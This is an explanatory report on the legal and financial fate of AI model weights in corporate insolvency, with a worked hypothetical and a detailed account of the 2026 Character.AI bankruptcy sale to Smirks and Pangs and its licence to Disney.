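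Delaware, where Character.AI filed, is in the Third Circuit, one of the regional groups of federal courts. A company that reorganises there around a licensed model therefore needs the licensor's cooperation, and Baker Donelson points out that the licensor can refuse or charge heavily for it.

The tests matter if the buyer acquires the company's shares through a reorganisation plan, but not if it buys the model files themselves, because that sale needs the licensor's consent in every court. In *Institut Pasteur v. Cambridge Biotech* (1997), the First Circuit let a bankrupt company keep its patent licences even though a competitor of the licensor was buying all its shares, because the licensee was legally still the same company. An AI developer could try the same approach in an actual-test court, unless its licence ends on a change of control.

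Doubts about whether copyright covers weights could weaken the licensor's position, because section 365(c)(1) helps a licensor only if some other law entitles it to refuse a new licensee. If copyright doesn't cover weights, a licence to use them may be an ordinary contract, which a bankrupt company can normally assign. A licensor could reply that its licence also covers patents, software or trade secrets. No court is known to have ruled on this argument in a case about a model.

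Open-weight models cause fewer difficulties, because a buyer can usually download the original and accept its licence directly, but the terms still need checking. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) lists limits on commercial use and volume, branding requirements and bans on using a model to develop a competitor. Some licences also require the owner of a modified model to share it on the same open terms, which would make exclusive ownership impossible. Baker Donelson says that a sale may trigger termination or renegotiation. Henderson and Lemley doubt that many of these terms are enforceable without copyright in the weights, but a cautious buyer would probably pay less for a model that breaches them.

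### What a model is worth

Appraisers normally value intellectual property in three ways, and weights fit none of them well. One is the cost of replacing the model, which is often much less than the company spent because training methods and open-weight alternatives have since improved. Another is comparison with similar sales, but there are very few, and most include other assets. In *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*, Geoghegan (2026) put Character.AI's two proposed deals at $44.7 million in total, but that figure doesn't show what the models alone would fetch.

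The third method is to estimate the income the model will earn. Suppose a model will bring in C dollars of profit in its first year, its profit then shrinks by a fraction d each year, and the buyer wants an annual return of r. If the profit arrives at the end of each year, the model is worth:

Value = C ÷ (r + d)

If a model earned $4 million in its first year and its profit never declined, it would be worth $16 million to a buyer who required a 25% return. If newer models halved its profit every year, it would be worth only $5.3 million. Small errors in estimating how fast a model will become obsolete can therefore change this value more than anything in the company's accounts. Both figures assume that the buyer has the engineers, computing power and licences to keep making money from the model.

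### A worked example

Larch is a hypothetical company that sells a model for reading insurance claims. It made the model by fine-tuning weights licensed from a larger developer. Larch owes its bank $5 million, and the bank has a lien on Larch's intellectual property. Several publishers say Larch trained on their manuals without permission. Larch files for bankruptcy in Delaware.

What Larch can sell depends partly on how it did the fine-tuning. In one common method, engineers leave each table of base weights, W₀, unchanged and train two much smaller tables, B and A, whose product adjusts it:

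W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. B and A, at a typical width of 16, together contain about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. If Larch stored B and A in a separate file, known as an adapter, it can hand them over without the base. If it merged them into the base and kept only the result, it can't deliver its own work without the licensor's. Even with a separate adapter, Larch has to check whether the base licence restricts selling anything made from the base.

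Suppose the model is worth $5.3 million to a buyer with no legal problems. The licensor wants $1 million to accept the buyer as a licensee. The buyer also sees a 20% chance that its own use of the model will lead to a $4 million copyright bill, an expected cost of $0.8 million. The most it should offer is:

$5.3 million − $1 million − $0.8 million = $3.5 million

The bank receives that money, less the costs of the sale, and is still owed at least $1.5 million. The other creditors get nothing from the model. The bank can also bid for the model itself, using the debt instead of cash, and could end up owning weights it doesn't know how to run. But Baker Donelson warns that weights may not fit the standard descriptions of property in loan agreements. If the lien doesn't cover the weights, the bank has to share the money with the other creditors.

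| Item | What the buyer gets | What the sale can't provide |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | The file and the trade secret, free of the bank's lien | Certain copyright protection |
| Base weights | A right to use them, if the licensor consents | Any right to them if it refuses |
| Publishers' claims | Protection from claims over Larch's past conduct | Protection for the buyer's own copying and use |
| Customers' insurance files | Whatever privacy law and Larch's policy allow | Freedom to use them for any purpose |
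| Copies held by former staff | The right to sue anyone who took one improperly | Proof that no copies exist |

If the licensor refuses, the adapter is almost useless, because it only works with that base. A buyer could still use Larch's training examples and code to redo the fine-tuning on an open-weight model. In that case the examples would be worth more than the weights, if Larch had the right to sell them.

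### Privacy rules and state law

The Bankruptcy Code restricts the sale of personal data more clearly than the sale of models. Under section 363(b)(1), a bankrupt company whose privacy policy prohibits the transfer of customers' personal information can sell it only if the sale is consistent with the policy, or if an independent privacy ombudsman has examined the sale and the court finds that no one has shown it would break other laws. The ombudsman advises the judge but can't veto the sale. Character.AI's policy was ambiguous because it allowed disclosure in a sale of the business, while a notice on the website told users that the company did not sell personal information for money. The judge ordered the appointment of an ombudsman, according to Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

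The leading recent case is that of 23andMe, a genetic-testing company whose customer data a court allowed to be sold in 2025 to a nonprofit linked to its founder. Baker Donelson reports that, in the court's view, state privacy laws still apply to such sales. ABI's one-line summary, *23andMe Holding Co., In re* (2025), instead describes the existing privacy policies as "overriding state consent concerns". Both could be right if the court accepted that state law applied but found that customers had already given enough consent.

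These rules probably allow a company to sell a model trained on private conversations even when it can't sell the conversations. The Code's definition of personal information covers details that customers supplied, such as names, addresses and account numbers, but it doesn't clearly cover a weights file. Yet models sometimes memorise personal details from their training data and repeat them. An ombudsman who examines only the databases could miss this. A regulator that objects to the training itself may need a deletion order.

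State governments can also invoke 28 U.S.C. 959(b), a federal statute that requires trustees and bankrupt companies to "manage and operate" property according to the laws of the state where it is located, as quoted in Business Law Today's *The Barton Doctrine*. The attorneys general opposing Character.AI's sale rely on this duty, according to Athrappully's *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information* (2026). They argue that the company can't use bankruptcy to avoid state privacy law and that it can't transfer the platform without the safeguards that state chatbot laws require.

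Their argument is strong while the chatbot is running, because the company is plainly operating it. It is weaker for weights nobody is using, because some courts have held that a trustee who is only selling off property doesn't "manage and operate" it. It is also hard to say where a model is situated when its files are on servers in several states.

### Can a trustee abandon a dangerous model?

Section 554 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a trustee abandon property that costs more to keep than it is worth. Abandoned property normally returns to the bankrupt company, which may by then have no staff or money. In *Midlantic* (1986), the US Supreme Court limited this power. Quanta Resources, a waste-oil processor, had gone bankrupt and left oil contaminated with toxic chemicals at sites in New York and New Jersey. Its trustee abandoned the New York site and withdrew the guards and fire protection.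 The court held, by five votes to four, that a trustee can't abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. The majority, which relied partly on section 959(b), limited this exception to laws that address imminent and identifiable harm.

No known court ruling or scholarly article applies *Midlantic* to an AI model. The argument would be hard to win because a state would need a safety law that the abandonment itself would break, and would have to show that the model posed an imminent danger. Leaking oil can poison people on its own, but a weights file does harm only if someone obtains and misuses it. The case would be stronger if tests had shown that the model could help with serious attacks and the trustee was about to leave it on an unsecured server.

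Quanta's trustee wanted to avoid an expensive clean-up, but deleting a known weights file costs almost nothing. A judge worried about a model being abandoned could tell the AI company's trustee to erase it first. The *Midlantic* ruling is about abandonment, so it would not help stop a trustee from selling a dangerous model to a careless buyer.

The most relevant ruling on digital property is *BlockFi Inc* (2025), from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of New Jersey. BlockFi, a former cryptocurrency lender, spent millions of dollars storing and protecting customer data during its bankruptcy. The judge let it abandon and destroy the remaining data, which had no significant value to the company and might be stolen by hackers. Regulators received advance notice so they could request records first. The opinion doesn't mention *Midlantic*, but its reasoning would support deleting a worthless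 model that is expensive to secure. Advance notice would also give safety researchers or regulators a chance to ask for a copy.

### The UK and the EU

In the UK, a failing company often enters administration, in which an insolvency specialist takes over from the directors. The administrator can usually sell the company's assets without court approval, sometimes on the day of appointment. This is faster and attracts less publicity, but gives outsiders less chance to object before the weights are sold. If a lender has a fixed claim on the weights, the administrator must normally get the lender to release it or ask a court to override it. UK law has no general equivalent of the US power to assign contracts without the other party's consent, so the buyer of a fine-tuned model would usually have to negotiate with the owner of the base model.

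EU countries have their own insolvency laws, while EU rules determine which country's courts handle a cross-border case. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, copyright in weights is as doubtful in the EU as in the US, but the EU's special right for databases is a strong candidate for protecting them. This right protects a substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting data, and doesn't require a human author's creativity. It might not apply to weights, because EU law defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight means nothing without the others. The right is also reserved for makers based in the EU, so a US developer's weights wouldn't qualify.

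## What happened to Character.AI's models in its 2026 bankruptcy?

Many of these rules apply in the Character.AI case, which involves a section 363 sale in Delaware, a non-exclusive licence, models that are probably built on other developers' weights, and a dispute about private data. By 4 December 2026 the company had chosen two buyers. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a new company backed by an investment fund, would own the chatbot platform and its AI models. Disney would receive a permanent licence to some of the technology. Judge Brendan Shannon still has to approve both deals.

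### How the company ran short of money and staff

Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021, and investors valued it at $1 billion two years later. The service was expensive to run because people used it for an average of two hours a day, according to CNA. *Les documents relatifs à la faillite de Character.ai*, an article on the French technology site Developpez, summarises court papers showing that the company spent $56.1 million on computing between January and August 2026, or about $7 million a month, and $19.7 million on pay. Monthly revenue almost doubled, from $2.8 million in December 2025 to $5.3 million in August, but still didn't cover computing costs.

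Character.AI earned about 44 cents per active user in August and spent 58 cents per user on computing, according to an estimate in Finance.ua's *Первый громкий крах ИИ-стартапа. Почему Character. ai продают*. The estimate is based on about 12 million monthly users. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports more than 20 million, which would lower both figures but leave computing costs about a third higher than revenue.

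Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Given its August revenue, that implies monthly costs of $13 million to $14 million, roughly $4 million to $5 million more than it spent on computing and pay in an average month. Legal bills probably explain part of the difference. Families had sued over children's suicides and self-harm, and authorities in the US, the UK, Italy, Russia and Australia were investigating.

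Managers had already moved to cheaper open models, reduced the staff and almost halved the computing bill, which had been $13.8 million a month in late 2024. Finance.ua reports that they also approached 28 potential partners for funding and received one offer, which proved unworkable.

Yet the company had about $57 million in cash and investments when it filed, enough to cover six or seven months of losses. The loss of staff was more urgent, and by late summer managers doubted that the company could survive the rate at which people were leaving. That September, Disney hired most of the employees and let them keep the company running while it looked for a buyer. Disney took 66 of the 86 staff, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, a Swedish report that draws on Reuters. They included the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, who became Disney's first chief technology officer.

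Business Standard's *Disney offers jobs to Character.AI staff after chatbot startup's bankruptcy* reports that Disney required its purchase of Character.AI's technology to go through a bankruptcy court, citing the startup's shrinking cash and growing legal risks. A court sale could give Disney the technology while leaving the lawsuits with the old company. The filing was therefore partly a way to structure a deal that the two companies had begun to arrange weeks earlier.

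### From the filing to the auction

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 on 12 October and signed the licence agreement with Disney the next day. On 14 October, the company's lawyer, Erin Fay, told the court that no one had bid for the chatbot business or the user data. The company warned that it would wind the platform down if no suitable offer arrived. That would have left the creditors with models but no running service, and the company could have sold the models cheaply, shelved them or deleted them.

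On 4 November the judge approved the bidding rules and made Disney the stalking horse for the licence. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) set a bid deadline of 24 November and an auction date of 1 December. The rules also allowed a separate stalking horse for everything Disney didn't want. On 14 November Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs, which had been formed the day before.

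Three different prices for the platform have appeared in the press, and all of them are correct. Smirks and Pangs opened with $10 million in cash and a promise to take over some of the company's obligations, according to Legal Reader. Its winning bid contained $24.7 million in cash, and CNA reports that non-cash items brought the total value to $32 million:

$24.7 million in cash + about $7.3 million in other value = about $32 million

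The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), gives only the larger figure, "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration", without a breakdown. Much of the non-cash part is probably obligations that the buyer will take over, since the opening bid included some. The cash offer more than doubled within a week after the judge approved the opening bid, which suggests real competition. The company named another bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, as the backup in case the sale falls through.

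Even the higher price is small for a service with millions of users. The cash is less than five months of revenue at August's rate. A year earlier, executives had discussed raising money at a valuation of more than $1 billion, about 33 times annual revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*.

The judge is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around 31 December. Those dates may slip, because the attorneys general and the court's privacy ombudsman asked for a seven-day delay on 3 December, Geoghegan reported. No ruling on that request was public by 4 December.

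### Which models Smirks and Pangs is buying

The sale almost certainly includes weights. Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026), a Brazilian report on the contract filed on 16 November, lists AI models "and their parameters" (in translation) among the assets. The buyer would also get the platform's software, the website, the phone apps, training datasets and data the company had not yet processed. With the training data and software, a competent team could repeat at least some of the company's fine-tuning.

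It is less clear which models these are. Character.AI stopped developing its own after the 2024 deal with Google, and by August 2025 it relied on open models from Meta, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and others, according to PYMNTS. Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI* quotes Anand telling Wired that year that the company had done "a lot of work" to move away from its own models. Neither account rules out that some of the old models remained in use or in storage.

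BetaKit's *Is Character.ai the first AI domino?* goes further and calls the company a "wrapper" that relied completely on models it paid to use. That seems inconsistent with the contract, because a company that only rented access to models would have no parameters to sell. More likely, Character.AI downloaded open-weight models, fine-tuned them for role-play and ran them on rented machines. This would also explain the large computing bill, since open-weight models are free to download but still cost money to run.

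If so, Smirks and Pangs is paying for the adaptation, and anyone else can still get the original models. The company will also have to follow the original developers' licences, though some of their restrictions apply only to very large services. Meta's Llama licences, for example, require separate permission from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, far more than Character.AI has ever had.

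If the company kept its older in-house models, they would be more distinctive because nobody can download them. But they are more than two years old, and the company replaced them with something cheaper.

### What Disney would receive

Disney's licence is worldwide and permanent and covers parts of the AI technology and the safety systems, according to Legal Reader. It doesn't include the platform or users' chat histories, Realtid reports. Press accounts describe the technology only in general terms and don't say whether Disney will get copies of the weights.

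Disney will probably receive some files, because a licence for a safety classifier is of little use without the classifier itself. The 66 people it hired could recreate much of the rest from experience. For them, the licence may mainly protect against a claim that they took trade secrets to Disney. Microsoft explained its licence from Inflection the same way.

The $20 million also pays for "certain Company claims." The announcement doesn't identify them, but a buyer in Disney's position might want any claims that the bankrupt company could bring against Disney or the staff it hired. Disney and the former employees had separately negotiated releases from legal liability. According to Realtid, the judge let the sale process go ahead without approving those releases and left them for a possible later decision.

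The licence is also tied to an earlier contract. On 18 September, more than three weeks before the filing, Disney agreed to provide Character.AI with "transition services", meaning that the staff Disney had hired would help keep the platform working for a limited time. The contract papers include an exclusivity and prepayment agreement. According to its court notice, Character.AI wants the judge to approve the licence and the services contract as a single transaction. A rival bidder for the licence would therefore have had to compete with a company that already employed most of the engineers and was keeping the product online.

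### Several owners of rights in one technology

If the judge approves the sales, at least three companies will have rights to technology Character.AI developed, and the makers of the open-weight models will keep their rights in the originals.

| Who | What right | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Smirks and Pangs | Ownership, subject to court approval | AI models and parameters, software, training data, brand and apps |
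| Disney | Permanent non-exclusive licence, subject to court approval | Parts of the AI technology and safety systems |
| Google | Non-exclusive licence from 2024, probably still in force | Character.AI's language-model technology as it stood then |
| Meta, DeepSeek and other developers | Whatever rights their open-weight licences reserve | The models that Character.AI adapted |

Google's position is the least certain, because coverage of the bankruptcy mentions its licence only as background. There are no reports that Character.AI has tried to end the licence or that Google has asked the court to protect it. Google would probably keep its rights, since the Bankruptcy Code gives some protection to companies that license technology from a bankrupt owner. The outcome may matter little to Google, because the technology it licensed is from August 2024 and the researchers who understood it have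 worked at Google since then.

The rights in the table only partly overlap. Google's licence predates most of the work on open-weight models, and Disney's covers a selection that may leave out the chatbot models. Still, Smirks and Pangs can't promise a future buyer exclusive rights to what it owns. Shared rights also complicate removing a model later. If a regulator ordered Smirks and Pangs to delete one because of its training data, Disney could still hold a lawful copy, and the regulator would need a second order to have that copy deleted.

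### $20 million for the licence and $180 million for the staff

Disney is spending far more on Character.AI's people than on its technology. It plans to pay the 66 employees $60 million a year, an average of about $900,000 each, according to Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained*, which cites Business Insider. There is also a $30 million pool for people who stay.

Business Today gives a total of $180 million over three years, including the pool. But $60 million a year already comes to $180 million without the pool, and Laughing Place's *After Hiring its CEO, Disney is Spending $60 million on Character.ai Employees* describes the pool as additional, which would bring the total to $210 million. Disney is therefore spending about nine or ten times as much on staff as on the licence.

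The comparison doesn't show that the weights are worth a tenth as much as the people who made them. The salaries pay for three years of future work, and Disney would have had to pay other engineers with similar skills too. The price of this particular team is only what Disney paid above the going rate, plus what it saved on recruiting. The licence is non-exclusive, covers only part of the technology and may not include the main weights.

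The price was probably also lower because Disney hired the staff before anyone could bid for the technology, which left other bidders with less reason to want it. State officials made this argument in court. The licence sold for exactly what Disney had offered in October, so the auction didn't show what someone else might have paid if the engineers had been available too.

The price of the platform is no better a guide to the models' value. Smirks and Pangs is also paying for a brand, apps, subscribers and advertising income, and taking on a business that loses money every month. Still, the two prices suggest that fine-tuned versions of free models don't sell for much once their developers have left. They are weak evidence of the value of a secret frontier model, which a buyer couldn't replace with a download.

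### The objections to the two sales

State attorneys general have opposed the sales from the start. On 14 October, 40 of them asked the court to protect young users. By 24 November, the bipartisan group had grown to 42, representing 41 states and the District of Columbia.

Archer (2026), in *State AGs Urge Judge To Reject Character.AI IP Sale*, reported that state attorneys general asked the judge to halt the Disney deal because Disney had locked up the sale before the bankruptcy began. They also complained that Disney would get the valuable technology and experienced employees while the bankrupt company kept the legal responsibilities. The US Trustee also objected to the sale process, but the judge allowed it to continue.

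The states' objection to the head start was reasonable, given the September contract and the hiring. The company's best answer is that it had little choice. It had already asked 28 potential partners for help, and without Disney's staff the platform might have failed before anyone could bid for it.

The second dispute was over who backed Smirks and Pangs. The contract named no parent company or investors. According to IBTimes UK, it also allowed foreign investors whose identities only Character.AI would learn. On 19 November the company asked the court to keep the backer's name confidential, arguing that disclosure could reveal investment plans and hurt the buyer's ability to compete. The US Trustee and the privacy ombudsman both objected.

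A few days later, a court filing identified the secret backer as Octave Fund I LLC, and the two officials withdrew their objections to the choice of bidder but kept the right to contest other parts of the deal. On 24 November the judge said he would approve the bidder, as Russ reported in *Character.AI's Ch. 11 Bidder OK'd After Identity Revealed* (2026). But a fund's name doesn't identify its investors, and KALW's *Bonta, others, sue to stop AI company from selling private conversations* (2026) reported on 30 November that the attorneys general were still questioning the ownership structure and the provision for undisclosed foreign investors.

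User data has caused the most alarm. The platform holds chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, including about 2.1 million that belong to people registered as minors. Some children had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with chatbots that posed as therapists or doctors. The records link each chat to a profile and an internet address, and the company had given risk scores to users it flagged.

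The US Trustee had said in October that the judge must appoint a privacy ombudsman, according to Geoghegan's *Watchdog Seeks Privacy Guardian In Character.AI Ch. 11 Sale* (2026). The attorneys general went further, asking the judge to reject the terms or at least remove children's chats and other sensitive data from the sale. They warned that the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour deletion requests, and that it could resell the data without telling anyone, according to Qazinform's *Character.AI data sale faces growing opposition from U.S. states*.

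Exame reports that the contract excludes any data that a valid deletion request legally required Character.AI to erase before the sale closed. This answers only part of the complaint, since it doesn't commit the buyer to accepting later requests. Character.AI also declares in the contract that it obtained all the necessary consents, including from parents where the law required them, but the states dispute whether those consents were good enough.

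### The company's reply

Character.AI made its main concession after the auction, announcing on 2 December that no accounts of users under 18, or data associated with them, would go to Smirks and Pangs. It also rejected the description of the deal as a sale of data to a data buyer. The company argued that the new owner would run the same service, and that adult users' records had to move with the platform so that people could keep their characters and conversations.

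This argument is reasonable for adults who want to keep using the service, but weaker for those who left long ago and may not know that the company still has their chats. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported in October that the company has told users they can delete their accounts or export their data. That only helps people who hear about it in time.

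Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* said the exclusion of minors appeared to address the states' concerns. The request for a delay came a day after the announcement, which suggests that the attorneys general wanted at least more time to check. The exclusion depends on the company knowing who is under 18, and children who gave a false age may be in the adult records. Some users who wrote to the chatbots at 15 are adults now, and the announcement doesn't say whether their old conversations will transfer. It also doesn't say what will happen to the excluded accounts, which would stay with a bankrupt company that has lost most of its staff.

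The exclusion may also not cover what the models learned. Futurism reported that Character.AI and its investors used to promote a "closed loop" in which users' conversations went back into the model as training data. It isn't known how much of this data went into the models now for sale, or whether any of it came from children. If some did, removing a child's account from the sale would leave the weights unchanged. The company would also have to search the training datasets in the contract for copies of minors' chats before handing them over.

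### Did anyone object to the sale of the models?

Apparently nobody objected on the ground that the models themselves were dangerous. The states came closest when they tried to stop Disney's licence, but their reported argument was about how Disney got the deal. The US Trustee's reported objections concerned the process, the hidden backer and personal data.

The attorneys general raised safety concerns about how the next owner would run the chatbots. Abigail Ryan, who represented the states at the first hearing, said they were willing to work with buyers on safeguards and didn't want past harms to "start over with a new purchaser". These concerns would apply equally to a buyer that discarded Character.AI's weights and ran the same characters on another model.

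This focus makes sense for these models. If they are adaptations of open-weight models, blocking the sale would restrict access to very little, because the originals are already public. The alleged harms came from long emotional conversations between chatbots and children, and depended on the product's design and audience as much as on the weights. The law also gave the objectors a clear way to raise privacy complaints, including an ombudsman, but no equivalent for complaints about a model.

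Even so, it is unclear who will maintain Character.AI's filters and age checks after the sale. Most of the people who do this work are now employed by Disney, whose transition services are temporary. The sale contract requires Smirks and Pangs to hire only one person, Character.AI's top lawyer, according to IBTimes UK. The announcement includes a promise that the new owner will maintain the company's "high safety and privacy standards", but no details of who will do so. The sale is due to close on 31 December, the day before chatbot safety laws take effect in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut.

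## When do failing companies release weights or code to the public?

Character.AI's two deals would bring in $44.7 million in cash, and it would probably have raised less if it had first released its models to the public. A company that owes money therefore has good reason to keep its models private. Some companies publish their work when they close, but the documented cases mostly involve application code. There is no well-documented case of a failing developer publishing the weights of a large model as it closed.

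### What companies have published

Kite, a San Francisco company, began work on an AI coding assistant in 2014 and gained 500,000 active users, but hardly any paid. When it closed in 2022, it put most of its code on GitHub under the BSD-3-Clause licence, which allows commercial use and modification, according to DevClass' *Kite AI coding pulled down to earth*. Analytics Drift reported that the release included the desktop program, plug-ins for code editors and a tool that collected code from GitHub. SourcePulse's *kiteco-public* describes the repository as an adapted version of the company's internal code, so publishing it took some work.

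None of these accounts lists trained models among the files. Kite's assistant ran on the user's own computer, so many developers presumably already had some of its models, though without permission to share them. Kite also sold businesses a server version with models it described as 25 times larger, and far fewer people would have had copies of those.

Embodied, which made a talking robot for children called Moxie, published software so that families could keep using the robot after the company's servers closed in January 2025. Techdirt's *Embodied Is Actually Trying To Release ‘Moxie’ Robots* reported that the chief executive had announced that former engineers were developing a replacement server, OpenMoxie, and that Embodied would then release "all necessary code and documentation".

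OpenMoxie runs on a home computer and does many of the jobs that Embodied's servers used to do, but it doesn't contain a language model. According to the instructions in DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a copy of the project, it relies on OpenAI's models to turn the child's speech into text and write the robot's replies, so the owner needs a paid OpenAI account. Daily missions and reading still work, but several newer activities are missing.

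OpenMoxie's code was free, but a robot could connect to it only if its owner had installed a final update before Embodied's servers shut down, according to Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die*. By that spring, owners could no longer install the update.

TensorZero, which made software for managing requests to other companies' language models, had already made its code public under the Apache 2.0 licence when it closed in June 2026. The company left the code on GitHub and stopped maintaining it.

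K-Scale Labs, a maker of humanoid robots, closed in November 2025 after failing to raise money, according to Mo in *Your Personal Open-Source Humanoid Robot for $8,999*. It had combined accessible hardware designs with K-Sim, a program for training robots to walk and handle objects in simulation. Customers had only five of its robots in October 2025, so the designs and software may well outlast the machines. It is unclear whether K-Scale also published any trained models.

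### Who can decide to publish

A solvent company's board has the most freedom to publish. TensorZero's board was in an unusually easy position because the company had no debt, so no creditor could object, and it could still return to investors more than half of the $7.3 million it had raised.

Investors may also want a failing company's product to survive. When Dark, a company that made a programming language, closed, its board and investors agreed to sell the product to employees. Its founder, Paul Biggar, explained that keeping the product going was in its users' interest, and that founders and investors don't enjoy being blamed for shutting down tools (quoted in Willison, 2025). Dark was not an AI developer, but the same reasoning could persuade an AI company's investors to give up a small sale price.

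Directors have much less freedom once the company can't pay its debts. In Delaware, where many US startups are incorporated, creditors of an insolvent company can sue its directors on the company's behalf for breaching their duties. If the company later files for bankruptcy, section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code also allows the trustee to challenge transfers it made while insolvent in the two years before filing, if it didn't receive "reasonably equivalent value" in return. State laws often allow the trustee to go back further.

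Publishing valuable weights for free looks very much like a fraudulent transfer under section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code, though no known ruling applies that section to published weights. A trustee can't collect files from thousands of strangers, so they would more likely sue the directors who approved the release. The directors' best defence would be that nobody would have paid for the model, and they would need evidence, such as a record of the buyers they had approached.

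After a bankruptcy filing, managers need the judge's approval to publish valuable weights, just as they would to sell them. Consider Larch, the hypothetical insurance-software company whose model was worth at most $3.5 million to a buyer. Suppose Larch published the model first, and its training records and customer contracts then sold for only $0.5 million. The loss to creditors would be:

$3.5 million − $0.5 million = $3 million

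A judge would be unlikely to approve a public release that cost Larch's creditors $3 million. But someone who wants the model to be public can buy it and publish it, if the base model's licence allows this. The buyer then bears the cost instead of the creditors. Creditors could also agree to a release, most plausibly if the company had enough other property to pay them in full.

The case for publication is stronger if no one wants to buy the model. A bankruptcy judge let BlockFi destroy data that was worthless to the company and expensive to protect. A judge could approve the free release of a worthless model on similar grounds. A cautious trustee might still prefer deletion, because publishing a model could expose the estate to new copyright or privacy claims. Character.AI's models would have raised this problem if no buyer had appeared, because the company may have trained them on users'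 private conversations.

A company's earlier promise to publish gives customers only limited protection. A public statement of intent may not be a contract. Even if the promise is binding, a bankrupt company can often reject a contract under which both sides still have obligations. Customers would then have a claim for damages alongside the other creditors and would probably recover only part of it. They are better protected if the company, while still solvent, grants the licence or places the files in escrow with a third party.

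### Can anyone withdraw a model that is already public?

A developer's failure normally doesn't cancel an open licence it has already granted. The copyright licence in Apache 2.0 is expressly "irrevocable". Lawyers generally treat the BSD licence that Kite used as permanent too, although it doesn't contain that word. Bankruptcy probably doesn't change this. In *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019), a case about a trademark licence, the US Supreme Court held that when a bankrupt company rejects a contract, it breaches the contract but doesn't revoke rights already granted. A company that buys the weights can release its next version on stricter terms, but people can keep using the old version under the old licence.

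Even a thriving company can't reverse a mistaken release. Microsoft published its WizardLM-2 model under the Apache licence in April 2024 and quickly deleted it because staff had not tested it for toxic output. By then, people had downloaded the model and shared it elsewhere. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) cites this case to argue for a new kind of licence that developers could change or withdraw.

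The proposed licence would let a developer ban a harmful use, require everyone to move to a corrected version, or prohibit all use of the model. The developer would have to act in good faith, treat all users alike and give them time to comply. For example, a developer might release a model that analyses how people walk in order to prevent workplace accidents. If it learned that others were using the model for mass surveillance, it could ban surveillance and give users 30 days to comply. It couldn't use this power simply to start charging for a model it had given away.

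The proposal would work poorly if the developer no longer existed, because nobody would be left to send the notice. A buyer might acquire the power to send notices along with the model, and would have to be trusted to use it fairly. Gagnon and colleagues also accept that changing the licence file alone would be unlikely to reach every later user. A business would probably obey a notice, but a criminal running the model at home would not, so the licence could help more with bias and ordinary defects than with deliberate misuse.

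Some uses of a published model still need the owner's permission. Mistral, for example, requires a commercial licence to offer Large 4 as a service. If a developer with similar terms dissolved without selling its rights, new customers would have nobody to ask for that licence. People could keep using the model within the free terms. Some might ignore the restriction because nobody seemed likely to enforce it, but someone could later buy the rights and enforce them.

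### Who fixes the model and develops it further?

Releasing a model to the public does not oblige anyone to maintain it. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* notice told owners that the company would provide no technical support, updates or patches, and directed them to a Reddit group for help. It also made owners responsible for security and legal compliance. Parents who installed OpenMoxie therefore took over work that the company's professional engineers used to do.

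Volunteers can fix ordinary code if enough of them care about it. They can also correct some faults in published weights by training them further, but this requires hardware, and they may have to test the whole model again because fixing one problem can cause another. In a survey of 1,411 developers reported in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27% named computing costs as a challenge in using open models, and 24% named maintenance and updates. Both problems are likely to be worse when the model's developer has gone.

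Volunteers who don't have all the training data can't remove a private or poisoned dataset and repeat the training. They can only train the finished model to behave differently. Lin and colleagues call a model "fully open and sovereign" only if the public can get all the data and code needed to rebuild it, without proprietary parts. As an exception, they accept widely available datasets as starting points.

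Few developers make complete releases. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. But Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released a national model's weights, data and training code. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) calls for more complete releases.

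A bankrupt company would usually find it harder to publish its training data than its weights. The data may include licensed books, customers' documents or private conversations, and someone would have to check which parts the company could lawfully release. Simulation avoids much of this difficulty. A robotics team with K-Sim and a suitable robot design can generate new practice runs and train a walking model without K-Scale's data or finished weights.

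### Who keeps the copies online?

Most people who use open-weight models get them from Hugging Face, which hosts more than three million models and a million datasets, according to State of AI's *The Frontier Labs Ate Hugging Face's Future. $13 Billion Is What's Left* (2026). When a developer fails, a trustee or buyer may take control of its Hugging Face account. They could take the model down, which would break software that downloads it automatically. This wouldn't cancel the licence or erase other people's copies, but new users might find only unofficial ones. Those users would need the original file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, to check that nobody had altered the model.

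Hugging Face is about to change owners, as The Next Web reported in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* (September 2026). Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep that promise, since people who download open models need processors to run them, and Nvidia sells those. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* supports open weights partly because they create competition among suppliers of models, chips and cloud services. Betaworks' *Hugging Face NVIDIA building actually open American AI* calls the purchase brilliant for open source AI, though Betaworks is an investor with a stake in that kind of technology.

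Having so many models depend on one company's decisions is a bigger worry than Nvidia closing the site. Nvidia could limit free storage, favour models that run best on its own chips or remove old models that few people download. A failed developer's model would be especially vulnerable, because no one would be paying for its storage or have a business reason to object.

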